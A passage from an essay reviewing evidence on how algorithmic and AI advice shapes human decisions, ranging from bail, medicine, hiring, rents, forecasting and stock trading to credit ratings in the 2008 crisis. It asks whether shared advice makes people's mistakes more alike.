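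A tool's influence can also fade. Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment from 2011. Megan Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail, but that releases rose only slightly and the changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. In Virginia, where judges saw risk scores when sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores affected sentences but produced no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In an earlier version, they noted that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. This decline is the opposite of the growing dependence that some models of long-run reliance predict, at least for tools that judges never much liked.

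A recommendation can change decisions even when it adds no information. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a natural experiment in which the recommendations given to Kentucky bail judges changed but the risk predictions stayed the same. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes certain decisions less risky for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the tool's advice is partly shielded from blame if the person then commits a crime, much like the loan officer who makes a bad loan on the model's advice.

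Advice with this much influence can change many decisions without making judges agree more often. Suppose 40% of judges would have been lenient in a borderline case, and the recommendation raises that to 54%. Two judges picked at random would have agreed 52% of the time without the recommendation and would agree about 50% of the time with it.

Elections give judges a common reason to follow the tool. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon after. Misconduct rates hardly changed. This result fits the theories of reputation better than Almog's experiment with freelancers did, presumably because a judge facing an election worries that a single released defendant will make the news.

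### Wrong scores in child protection

Child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers a rare test of whether people notice when a tool malfunctions. Workers who take calls about possible abuse or neglect see a risk score for each family and decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) compared these with the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval.

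This is what people hope a human in the loop will do. It probably helped that the workers had separate information, since they had spoken to the caller and could look at the family's history. It probably also helped that the errors came from a software fault, because a faulty score would often have clashed with what the worker had just heard. Errors are harder to catch when the person and the tool draw the same wrong conclusion from the same evidence, as Agarwal's radiologists and their algorithm could do with a single X-ray.

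Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills later ran a randomised trial in which child protection workers had access to a risk tool for some families but not others. With the tool, fewer children went to hospital with injuries, and racial disparities in the agency's contact with families narrowed. Workers kept the final decision and, unlike in Dane County, the advice improved outcomes. The headline results are about children's safety, though, and don't show whether workers' remaining mistakes became more alike.

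### Hospitals: better readings and weaker unaided skill

The strongest case for AI support in medicine is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women, whose full results Gommers and co-authors published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the images first, then most went to one radiologist and the riskiest went to two. Radiologists with AI found 80.5% of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant. AI had cut reading work by 44% in the interim results.

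Double reading pools two radiologists' judgments, and the hospital dropped it for most women. Detection still rose, plausibly because the software tends to miss different cancers from those a radiologist misses, while two radiologists with similar training overlook some of the same ones. If so, the AI was a more independent second reader than another radiologist. But the trial changed how work was allocated as well as the advice radiologists received, and its main results don't show whether radiologists across the programme now miss the same tumours.

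A study of colonoscopy in Poland suggests that using AI may, in the longer term, make doctors worse at finding growths without it. Budzyń and co-authors (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

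All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so they had already learned the skill. Budzyń and co-authors suggest that routine AI use may have made doctors less attentive when working without it. But the study was observational. The patients before and after were different people, and the doctors were performing more colonoscopies by the later period, so a change in patients or tiredness could explain some of the fall.

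By contrast, the trainees in He's study read scans better after a single session with AI, probably because they compared its readings with their own. A doctor who waits for a box to appear on the screen gets much less practice at making that comparison.

If the Polish result holds up, doctors would be less able to catch what the AI misses and would make more errors on days without it. Those errors wouldn't necessarily be more alike, since nineteen less attentive doctors could each overlook different growths.

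### Hiring: a person behind the filter

In hiring, many applicants may never reach the person who is supposed to decide. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4 million applications by 3 million people to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The models recommended 58% of applicants for the average position.

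Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, and the same was true of 4% of those who applied to ten. If 42% of applicants were rejected for each position, independently of the other positions, the figures would be about 3% and one in 6,000. Bommasani and colleagues used a more careful baseline that allows for differences between positions, and the observed share of people with no recommendations exceeded it for every number of applications. The 4% figure is based on few people, since only 522 applied to exactly ten positions and about 21 of them got no recommendation.

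Different employers rarely used the same model. The overlap arose mostly because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results across employers for 330 days, and models for different jobs often gave those results similar weight.

Part of the overlap may be unrelated to the shared vendor. Some people are better candidates than others, so recruiters working independently would also reject some of the same applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of ability and can't say how many of the coinciding rejections were mistakes. They compare their results with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, and rejections coincided only as often as chance would predict. But the researchers designed those applications to be equally appealing, which removes the main reason for independent recruiters to agree. Sarah Bana, who worked on the pymetrics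 study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that the study contains no causal evidence.

In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. When applicants applied only for the kinds of job that similar people had applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' recommendations had been independent.

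The employers make the final decision, but the average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to read. Bommasani and colleagues didn't observe what employers did with the recommendations, but they infer that recruiters seldom look at people the model doesn't recommend. They cite other research, with smaller applicant pools, in which applicants ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time.

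Suppose the bank's officers saw only the loans that the model recommended. They could still refuse bad borrowers, but the model's wrongful refusals would all stand, however good the officers' judgment was. The bank would never discover these mistakes because it would have no repayment records for those applicants. Bana advises employers to let a random selection of applicants through the first stage and see how they do.

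Averages across employers can hide this kind of patterned error. The vendor's audits combined all positions and found no racial disparity large enough to draw scrutiny under US guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately and found such a disparity against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test.

### Rents: when deciding alike is the harm

Landlords who use the same pricing software can do harm by charging similar rents, even if none of them makes a mistake. RealPage sells software that suggests rents for individual apartments, and for years it drew on private data from competing landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued, alleging that this let landlords align their prices instead of competing.

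Landlords could always decline a suggested rent, but how often they did is disputed. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2022, citing former RealPage employees, that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the suggestions. RealPage has said that such figures are greatly exaggerated and that its customers make their own pricing decisions. The government's complaint described features that made accepting a suggestion easier than declining it, such as a setting that accepted suggestions automatically. Even an accurate acceptance rate wouldn't show how much the suggestions influenced rents, because a landlord who takes $10 off a suggested rent has rejected the suggestion but still started from it.

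Estimates of the effect on rents also vary. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated that coordination through pricing software added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the average cost at $70 a month in December 2024. RealPage denies that its software raised rents and blames a housing shortage. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords using such software responded faster to the market and cut rents more in a downturn, so part of the similarity in their prices probably reflects better information about demand.

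Under the settlement the Justice Department proposed in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least twelve months old, and the models may not estimate effects for areas smaller than a state. The company must also change features that discouraged price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Landlords remain as free as before to follow the software's advice, but the terms limit how much of one landlord's private information can influence the advice given to another.

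### Forecasters after ChatGPT

Metaculus is a website where people forecast public events, so researchers can compare a crowd's judgments with what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro first asked three language models from different companies to forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Averaging three forecasts whose errors correlate that strongly is only slightly better than using one.

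The figure probably overstates how similar the models' own faults are, because events that surprise everyone push all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, the models could have done a good deal better, since the best one had an average squared error of 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the Metaculus crowd.

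Spiro then tested whether the models had pulled the crowd towards them. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first from February 2023 onwards:

change in crowd forecast = constant + β₁ × (outcome − earlier forecast) + β₂ × (models' forecast − earlier forecast)

The first coefficient measures movement towards the truth as news arrived, and the second, β₂, measures any additional movement towards the models. The crowd did move towards the models, but movement towards the truth accounted for nearly all of it. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023, with a 95% interval from −0.027 to 0.073. If the real effect were as large as this estimate, a study of this size would detect it only 23% of the time.

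A null result with so little power can't rule out a small influence, but it does seem to rule out a large one. β₂ works much like a weight on advice for the whole crowd, and even the top of the interval is far below the 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for individuals. Still, we can infer little from the result about forecasters in 2026. Few forecasters would have been using ChatGPT after three months, and none could have consulted the models in the test, which came out later. Metaculus also publishes a weighted median, which barely moves if a minority copies an AI.

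A third comparison suggests that the models may have learned their biases from what people had written. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd tended to overestimate the chance of events in the same subject areas as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five areas. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28, but with so few areas the change could easily be due to chance. If the models did learn their biases from people, they resemble the adviser in the algebra whose error matches the officers' common bias. Such advice makes people more confident in a mistake they were already making, and consulting a second model is unlikely to reveal it.

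### Gaps in the records

Outside the randomised trials, organisations choose when to adopt a tool and usually change other things at the same time. Kentucky introduced risk assessment as part of a wider reform, and the Polish clinics became busier. An employer may buy screening software because applications are already overwhelming its recruiters. Differences before and after adoption therefore combine the tool's effect with the effects of these other changes and of the reasons for adopting it.

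Missing outcomes cause a more lasting problem, in hiring as well as in the courts. If a tool wrongly turns people away and everyone follows it, the mistake doesn't appear in the data. This makes overreliance hardest to detect when people always follow the tool, and the tool's next version may learn from the same data.

Few of these studies measure how similar different people's decisions are. Most report agreement with the tool, average accuracy, or outcomes for patients and defendants. Similarity would probably be easiest to measure in courts, because many already assign cases to judges more or less at random. If two judges receive comparable cases but one releases 90% of defendants and the other 60%, most of the difference comes from the judges. An experiment that showed judges the tool's score in some cases and withheld it in others could use existing court records to test whether seeing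 the score reduces that difference.

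## AI advice among investors

A stock market pools many investors' judgments, unlike a court where one judge decides each case. Every purchase pushes a price up a little and every sale pushes it down, so the price depends on what investors believe on balance. Their independent mistakes largely cancel out, but mistakes they share move the price, which makes markets a demanding test of shared advice.

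Suppose a million small investors each mistakenly buy or sell one share. If they choose independently, purchases and sales typically differ by about 1,000 shares (√1,000,000). If one in ten instead follows the same wrong recommendation from a chatbot, the difference is about 100,000 shares.

Lee, Shleifer and Thaler made a similar argument in 1991 about "noise traders", investors who trade for reasons unrelated to what a company is worth. Other investors can protect themselves by holding many different stocks if noise traders err independently, but not if they make the same mistake in many stocks at once. Better-informed traders can bet against the mistake and correct prices, but this is costly and risky because noise traders may push prices further off. A price fall can also force people who never made the mistake to sell, such as investors who borrowed to buy shares and must repay when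 the shares lose value.

Investors also trade alike when they all learn the same fact about a company. Researchers distinguish this from a shared mistake by looking at later prices. A price change based on information tends to last, while an overreaction reverses within days.

### What happens when ChatGPT goes down

Researchers rarely know which investors have consulted a chatbot, so several have studied ChatGPT outages. When a technical fault takes ChatGPT offline for an hour or two, investors lose access for a reason unrelated to the stock market. Any change in trading during the outage therefore roughly measures the chatbot's usual effect.

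Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* that trading volume in US stocks fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article for Singapore Management University, that the study used eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average, and that volume fell by roughly 10% of its average. The fall didn't begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT for research and not to place orders. Volume fell more for companies that had released news that day, and more among institutional investors than among small ones.

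The fall in trading volume shows that AI affects investors' decisions, but not that it makes those decisions alike. Cheng and colleagues also found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run, which would be surprising if the chatbot had mainly spread a common error.

### Signs of herding among small investors

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) uses the same approach to look for herding and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. The study covers 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 and 2,340 US stocks. It identifies small investors' trades by their prices, because brokers often fill these orders away from the exchange at a fraction of a cent better than the public price. For each stock, it compares every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days.

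| | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Volume of small investors' trades | −5.6% |
| Number of small investors' trades | −6.3% |
| How one-sided small investors' orders were | no significant change |
| How far a trade moves the price | −15% |
| Cost of trading (effective spread) | −4.4% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

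The best evidence for herding is that stocks moved together less when ChatGPT was down. A single common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market normally, but 11.4% during outages. Three measures of disagreement among investors also rose, but they are indirect because they are based on unusually heavy trading in a stock. They are also hard to interpret here because small investors were trading less overall.

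Xiaoxue He argues that the similarity reflects overreaction. When ChatGPT was available, prices fell further in the few minutes after heavy selling by small investors, then rebounded three to five days later. ChatGPT outages weakened this pattern, though most of the estimates are only marginally significant. Outages weakened it less for companies with a lot of recent news, where ChatGPT has more material to draw on and is perhaps less likely to give everyone the same answer. Small investors' buying showed no such reversal.

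The proposed link to trading costs is that small investors usually buy after prices fall and sell after they rise, which gives other traders someone to trade with. They followed this pattern more strongly during ChatGPT outages, so ChatGPT may normally draw their attention to the same news and make them less willing to trade against the crowd.

However, the most direct measure of herding showed nothing. It is the order imbalance:

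order imbalance = (purchases − sales) / (purchases + sales)

If 40 small investors buy a stock in five minutes and 25 sell it, the imbalance is 15/65, or 0.23. If ChatGPT's advice led investors to trade on the same side, imbalances should have been smaller during its outages. They did not change significantly, and the estimate was a slight increase. The imbalance did vary more from one interval to the next during outages, which Xiaoxue He takes as a sign that ChatGPT normally coordinates investors. But some of that variation arises because an imbalance calculated from fewer trades is less stable. If investors traded independently, 6.3% fewer trades would by itself increase the size of the swings by about 3%.

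It is also hard to see how losing about 6% of small investors' trades could reduce market-wide volatility by more than a quarter. One possible explanation is that professionals use ChatGPT too, as the drop in institutional trading in the earlier study suggests. In that case, the market may have been calmer because some professionals were absent, which would be weak evidence of herding among small investors. Chance may also have contributed. The data contain 1.56 million observations, and the statistical tests allow for correlation between observations from the same day, but there were only 21 outages.

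The study has no record of what people asked ChatGPT or which accounts used it, so it can't show that the people who took the advice were the ones who traded alike.

### Two explanations for a calmer market

Cheng and colleagues also found that trades moved prices less and returns varied less during outages, but they attribute this to a fall in informed trading. A dealer who sells shares to someone who knows more tends to lose money, and so charges everyone a wider margin when such people are trading. If ChatGPT helps some investors become well informed, an outage reduces dealers' risk and makes trading cheaper. Xiaoxue He instead attributes the change to overreacting traders leaving the market or calming down. A drop in trading costs fits either explanation, so the main evidence for choosing between them is what prices do later, and the two studies disagree about that.

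*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* suggests how both could be right. In its model, each additional investor who uses a language model brings more information into the market but also shares more errors with the other users. As adoption spreads, prices therefore become more efficient up to a point, then less efficient. In data based on ChatGPT outages, the gains peaked about 10.5 months after ChatGPT's launch, around October 2023.

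All of the outages in the more favourable study happened before that peak, while the 21 in Xiaoxue He's study continue through 2024. But at least nine of those 21 also came before the peak, so timing can explain only part of the disagreement. The same paper found that small investors' profits improved relative to those of institutions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the chatbot mainly makes small investors overreact together.

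An earlier natural experiment also suggests that ChatGPT may have been helping investors diversify. Xiaoxue He describes a study by Even-Tov and co-authors which found that when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, the investments within people's portfolios became more correlated and the portfolios more volatile, with no change in performance. This result concerns the similarity of stocks within a portfolio, though, and investors could all become better diversified by buying the same stocks.

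Outage studies probably understate the influence of AI as a whole, because an investor who can't reach ChatGPT can ask Claude or Gemini. *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?* (LeCompte, 2026) describes a March 2026 paper by Lu, Xu and Vulicevic that addresses this problem. The paper covers outages from March 2023 to November 2025 at all three providers, which together account for nearly 80% of language-model use. It separates severe failures at one provider from failures at several, and examines how share prices react to news released during an outage that lasts beyond the market's close. If investors switch between chatbots, simultaneous failures at several providers should have the largest effect.

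Evidence from more speculative markets is less favourable to AI. Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) used a failure of generative AI as a natural experiment to study cryptocurrency trading. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) cites their study as field evidence that access to generative AI led to algorithmic monoculture in that market. Monoculture seems likely there because cryptocurrencies have few earnings reports or other company facts that could lead two users of the same model to different conclusions.

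Peng, Wang and Zhang found a similar problem on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for risky bets on shares. Users turned to AI when small investors were buying heavily, and the AI-written posts prompted more discussion and amplified noise trading. They attribute this to how a platform is run and what its users want, rather than to the technology itself. Unlike private advice, a chatbot answer posted on a forum can reach thousands of people who never asked for it.

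### AI agents in trading experiments

The most encouraging laboratory evidence comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the US Federal Reserve system. They repeated a 2009 experiment, replacing its 32 financial professionals with language-model agents. The agents traded an asset that was worth 50 unless news had changed its value to 0 or 100. Each agent received a private signal that was right 70% of the time and could see earlier trades. The agents took turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and a simulated dealer adjusted the price after each trade.

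In one version, everyone knew that news had affected the asset's value. The price already reflected the earlier trades, so the best policy was always to follow one's own signal. In the other version, there was only a 15% chance that such news existed. The dealer didn't know whether it did and adjusted the price cautiously, so copying earlier traders could be profitable.

| | Professionals, news certain | AI, news certain | Professionals, news uncertain | AI, news uncertain | AI told to maximise profit, news uncertain |
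|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Made the same trade whatever their signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Made that trade in order to go with the crowd | 5% | 0% | 6% | 0% | 47% |

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational" and suggest that more use of AI advice could mean fewer bubbles. But the models avoided herding partly because they failed to use helpful evidence. In one session, earlier trades made the asset worth 96 to an agent with a good signal and 83 to one with a bad signal, so either should have bought at the price of 62. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored the earlier trades, valued the asset at 70 with a good signal and 30 with a bad one, and chose to sell if its signal was bad. Across the uncertain version, herding would have been more profitable about 37% of the time, but the models never did it.

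When Hansen and Lee gave the agents extra guidance on maximising profit, herding became the agents' most common behaviour, and their average expected profit roughly quadrupled. The researchers see this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning a financial firm would probably do before using such a model. So the tools firms use may herd far more than the models in the main experiment.

The models' independence also depended on the colours used for the signals. When green meant good news and red meant bad news, the models followed their signals 99% of the time. When the researchers swapped the colours, this fell to 51%, and a quarter of the decisions were plain errors, such as buying on bad news.

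These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may take more account of other traders. *Machine Spirits* (2026) placed language models in an asset market based on a 2008 experiment. Google's Gemini 3 Flash worked out how other traders were predicting prices and used this to earn more, which made the market more volatile. The model also recognised parts of the original experiment from its training data, so it may trade differently in an unfamiliar market.

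In other simulations, AI traders make prices more accurate. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the price followed the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced noise traders, with each of the three models tested. But the noise traders bought and sold at random, so almost any trader who paid attention to value would have been an improvement.

None of this is strong evidence about people who take advice. Each agent in the Federal Reserve experiment received an independent private signal. Investors who ask the same chatbot about the same company may not have independent information, because the chatbot's answer serves as their signal. In the uncertain version of the experiment, three of the four models always followed their signal. If every agent had received the same signal, agents running those models would all have made the same trade, which would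 not count as herding under the experiment's definition.

Unlike AI traders, human investors decide whether to ask for advice, phrase the question in their own way, and usually move their judgment only part of the way towards the answer. This should make them less alike than a group of identical AI traders. But people can also be overconfident or borrow to make larger bets, and a shared tip then moves prices further.

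In a test closer to a request for a stock tip, Ballestero and colleagues asked 16 language models and about 300 people to name things such as a city or a make of car. With no reward for matching or differing, 92% of the models' answers on cars were Toyota, while the people's most common answer, Ford, got 29%. The researchers then rewarded participants for giving a different answer from their partner. Two copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. Two different models matched 8% of the time, so using several models reduced the overlap.

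Investors often want to differ from one another, because a stock stops being a bargain once everyone has found it. Many people who ask a chatbot for an overlooked stock could easily get the same name. However, these tests had no wrong answer, and a chatbot given a customer's savings, age and existing investments has more grounds for varying its advice.

### When a banker has the last word

Cathy Yang, Kevin Bauer, Xitong Li and Oliver Hinz (2025) ran a field experiment with a large European savings bank. Some customers received investment advice from an AI alone, and others from a banker who worked with the AI and had the final say over the advice. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and it made customers more likely to follow the advice, especially when the investment was risky. As a result, customers who had a banker were financially better off in this experiment.

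Further tests suggested that customers followed the advice more readily because a person's involvement simply made it more appealing, and apparently not because they thought the banker had improved it.

This is good for a bank whose tool gives sound advice, but worrying for independence, because having a human in the loop led customers to give more weight to advice that came largely from one system. If bankers rarely change the AI's recommendations, their customers' investments could end up more alike than if the bank had sent the same recommendations under the AI's name. The experiment did not test this, since it measured whether customers followed the advice, not how similar their portfolios became.

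### What regulators fear and what researchers have measured

Financial regulators began warning that AI could cause herding soon after ChatGPT's launch. In July 2023, Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said AI could make markets more fragile because investors might act alike after "getting the same signal from a base model or data aggregator" (quoted by Ballestero and colleagues).

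Hansen and Lee summarise similar concerns from other official bodies. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned in 2024 that trading could become more correlated if many firms relied on similar models. In 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, attributed a similar danger to dependence on a few providers. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that herding was among the most frequently cited risks of generative AI in capital markets.

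These warnings describe what could happen, and most were made before there was much evidence either way. Regulators have started to use the outage studies. According to Chong, the Financial Stability Board cited the study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao as an example of how to measure AI's effect on price volatility. That study supports the claim that investors now use AI enough to affect markets, but its finding on long-run prices is favourable. Xiaoxue He's paper is closer to what regulators fear, but it covers ordinary trading days, when the harm was somewhat more volatile prices and slightly more expensive trading. It does not test whether AI advice would cause investors to sell together in a crisis, the outcome that would matter most to a central bank.

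The Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny measure is a standard way to measure herding directly. It compares the share of traders in a stock who are buying with the share who are buying across all stocks, then subtracts the difference that chance would produce. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026), a survey, found no study among those it reviewed that applied such measures to AI agents trading in a live market. To apply them to people who take AI advice, a researcher would also need to know who had consulted the AI. Brokers with their own chatbots could record this.

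A wider choice of chatbots would reduce the dependence that worries the Bank of England, but the chatbots' advice might still not be independent. Ren and colleagues describe tests in which language models read a report on a company and largely copied the analyst's rating in it, even when the rating was fake. Investors who consult different chatbots may therefore still follow the same analyst.

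## Credit ratings and the 2008 crisis

Long before chatbots, investors who couldn't examine every bond themselves took advice from credit rating agencies. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. The ratings they sell are opinions, which investors may ignore. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, notes that the agencies still defend ratings in court as protected speech. In 2007 and 2008 thousands of these ratings proved wrong, and institutions around the world that had bought the same kinds of security lost money at the same time.

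### How an agency makes a rating

S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, through AA, A and BBB down to D, for a borrower in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into finer steps called notches. Moody's has equivalent grades with names such as Aaa and Baa3. Ratings of BBB− (Baa3 at Moody's) or higher are investment grade, and lower ratings are "junk".

The borrower or the bank that arranges the security usually pays for the rating. An analyst at the agency gathers information, runs a model and recommends a grade to a committee, which votes and can depart from the model. So people have already reviewed the advice before it reaches an investor. Rating a company takes a lot of judgment about its business and finances. For the securities at the centre of the crisis, the agencies relied more on simulations of whether enough money would come in to repay investors.

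### How an opinion became a rule

Regulatory hardwiring means writing ratings into law or regulation, so that a rating determines what an institution may hold or how much capital (money to absorb losses) it needs. US bank regulators did this as early as 1936, when they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. Partnoy says hardwiring grew mainly from the mid-1970s. He argues that the rating business was small and not very profitable before regulators used ratings.

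In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) built credit ratings into its capital rules for firms that trade securities. It created a category of "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" to define whose ratings counted. The most important test for recognition was whether the main users of ratings already considered an agency credible. An agency that was already popular could therefore gain legal status, which gave more investors a reason to use it.

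A 1984 law let many banks and pension funds treat mortgage securities rated AA or better much like US government bonds. Money market funds, which people use in place of bank deposits, could hold only highly rated securities. The capital that insurers had to hold also came to depend on ratings. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together US state insurance regulators, has its own scale of six risk grades. Before the crisis, if an agency had rated a security, the association simply converted that rating into one of its own grades.

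Private contracts had a similar effect. A fund's investment mandate, set out in its contract or prospectus, limits what the manager may buy, and many mandates require an investment-grade rating. A pension fund's trustees can check a rating more easily than a manager's judgment. John Campbell and Glen Taksler calculated in 2003 that institutions with rating-based restrictions accounted for more than half of the US corporate bond market.

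Suppose an insurer's analyst thinks that a certain BBB bond is safe and a certain AAA bond is not. The insurer can buy the BBB bond instead, but it then needs more capital. Loan officers who overrule a model face blame only if they turn out to be wrong, whereas the insurer needs the extra capital even if its analyst is right.

### Slices of mortgages

A mortgage-backed security pays investors from the monthly payments on a pool of home loans. The simplest kind gives every investor an equal share, but more often the arranging bank divides the security into slices, called tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. The bottom slice takes the first losses, and the top slice loses nothing until the slices below it are gone. A pool of mediocre loans can therefore support a large slice that looks very safe.

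Suppose a pool contains 100 loans of $1 each, every loan has a 10% chance of default, and a defaulted loan pays nothing. The bottom slice absorbs the losses from the first 15 defaults, the middle slice the next 5, and the top slice the remaining 80. The top slice loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the loans default independently, the chance of that is about one in 1,200.

But homeowners all live in the same economy. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a normal housing market and a 10% chance of a slump. Each loan has a 7% chance of default in a normal market and a 37% chance in a slump. The average is still 10 defaults, and the correlation between any two loans is only 0.09. Yet a slump would almost certainly cause more than 20 defaults, so the top slice now has about a 10% chance of losing money.

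Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, give the mathematics behind a family of models that the agencies used. If p is a loan's chance of default, which varies with the economy, and n is the number of loans,

variance of the default rate = (average p) × (1 − average p)/n + (1 − 1/n) × (variance of p)

Adding loans to a pool reduces the risk from their separate defaults but not the risk they share, just as adding loan officers to a group averages out their separate errors but not an error they all make. A rating model that underestimates the shared risk will rate a large pool as safe because it is large.

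The arranger of a collateralised debt obligation (CDO) buys many bonds, loans or slices of other securities, pools them and sells slices of the new pool. Suppose a CDO holds the middle slices of 100 mortgage pools like the one above, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 of those middle slices lose money.

| | All loans default independently | All loans share one housing market |
|---|---|---|
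| Average defaults per 100 loans | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that a pool's top slice loses money | 1 in 1,200 | about 1 in 10 |
| Chance that the CDO's top slice loses money | less than 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 10 |
| Average loss on a pool's top slice in a slump | – | 21% |
| Average loss on the CDO's top slice in a slump | – | nearly everything |

The CDO looks far safer than the mortgage pools if defaults are independent. If they aren't, it is far more dangerous than the pools, because a slump wipes out nearly all of the middle slices together and holding a hundred of them provides almost no protection.

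Real CDOs had this weakness. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined 534 CDOs from 2005 to 2007 that were built from slices of other securities. Each held about 150 securities on average, but about 70% of the holdings were securities backed by home loans, and another 19% were slices of other CDOs that mostly depended on housing too. Around three quarters of the holdings dated from 2005 or 2006.

### How badly the ratings failed

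More than half of the structured securities (those made by pooling and slicing) that Moody's rated received an AAA rating. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, pointed out in 2009 that only 12 companies in the world had an AAA rating in January 2008, compared with 64,000 structured securities.

In 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches, nearly a third of which had been AAA. The average downgrade was 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008. Benmelech and Dlugosz report that Moody's downgraded only 6.7% of tranches in 2008, but this figure is probably much too low. It is based on 442,908 tranches having ratings at the start of that year, whereas elsewhere they count 111,988. With the smaller number, the share is about 26%.

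By February 2009 financial institutions had written down their assets by $520 billion because of the crisis. CDOs built from slices of other securities accounted for $218 billion of this, more than four times as much as corporate lending. Citigroup lost $34.1 billion on these CDOs, the insurer AIG lost $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch lost $26.1 billion.

Estimates of how many AAA mortgage securities failed to keep their rating differ because they cover different groups. According to NAIC, the rating agencies cut to junk nearly 70% of all the securities that started as AAA. *Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis* (2011), which summarizes a two-year inquiry, puts the figure at over 90% for securities from 2006 and 2007, when lending standards were at their worst. That figure includes all 75 of the AAA securities from 2006 that contained loans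 from one lender, Long Beach. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded, though not necessarily to junk.

The commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction". The Senate inquiry reached a similar conclusion, as HousingWire reported in *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*.

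A downgrade is only a change in a rating agency's opinion. Many of the downgraded AAA mortgage securities eventually repaid most of what they owed, while the top slices of CDOs built from riskier slices of mortgage securities often lost most of their value, roughly as in the example above. The downgrades therefore overstate how much AAA investors lost overall, but they are a fair measure of how far the agencies had to revise their views.

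The agencies also made the same mistakes. S&P and Fitch initially gave the same rating to 81% of the tranches they both rated, and S&P and Moody's agreed on about 70% of the tranches they had in common. This agreement was a problem because the agencies turned out to share a blind spot about house prices, and an investor would have learned little about that blind spot by comparing their ratings.

The agencies' ratings may have agreed more than their analyses did, because arrangers could adjust a deal until each agency rated the top slice AAA. But such adjustments would also make a second AAA rating less informative than it looked.

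### Whether buyers looked past the rating

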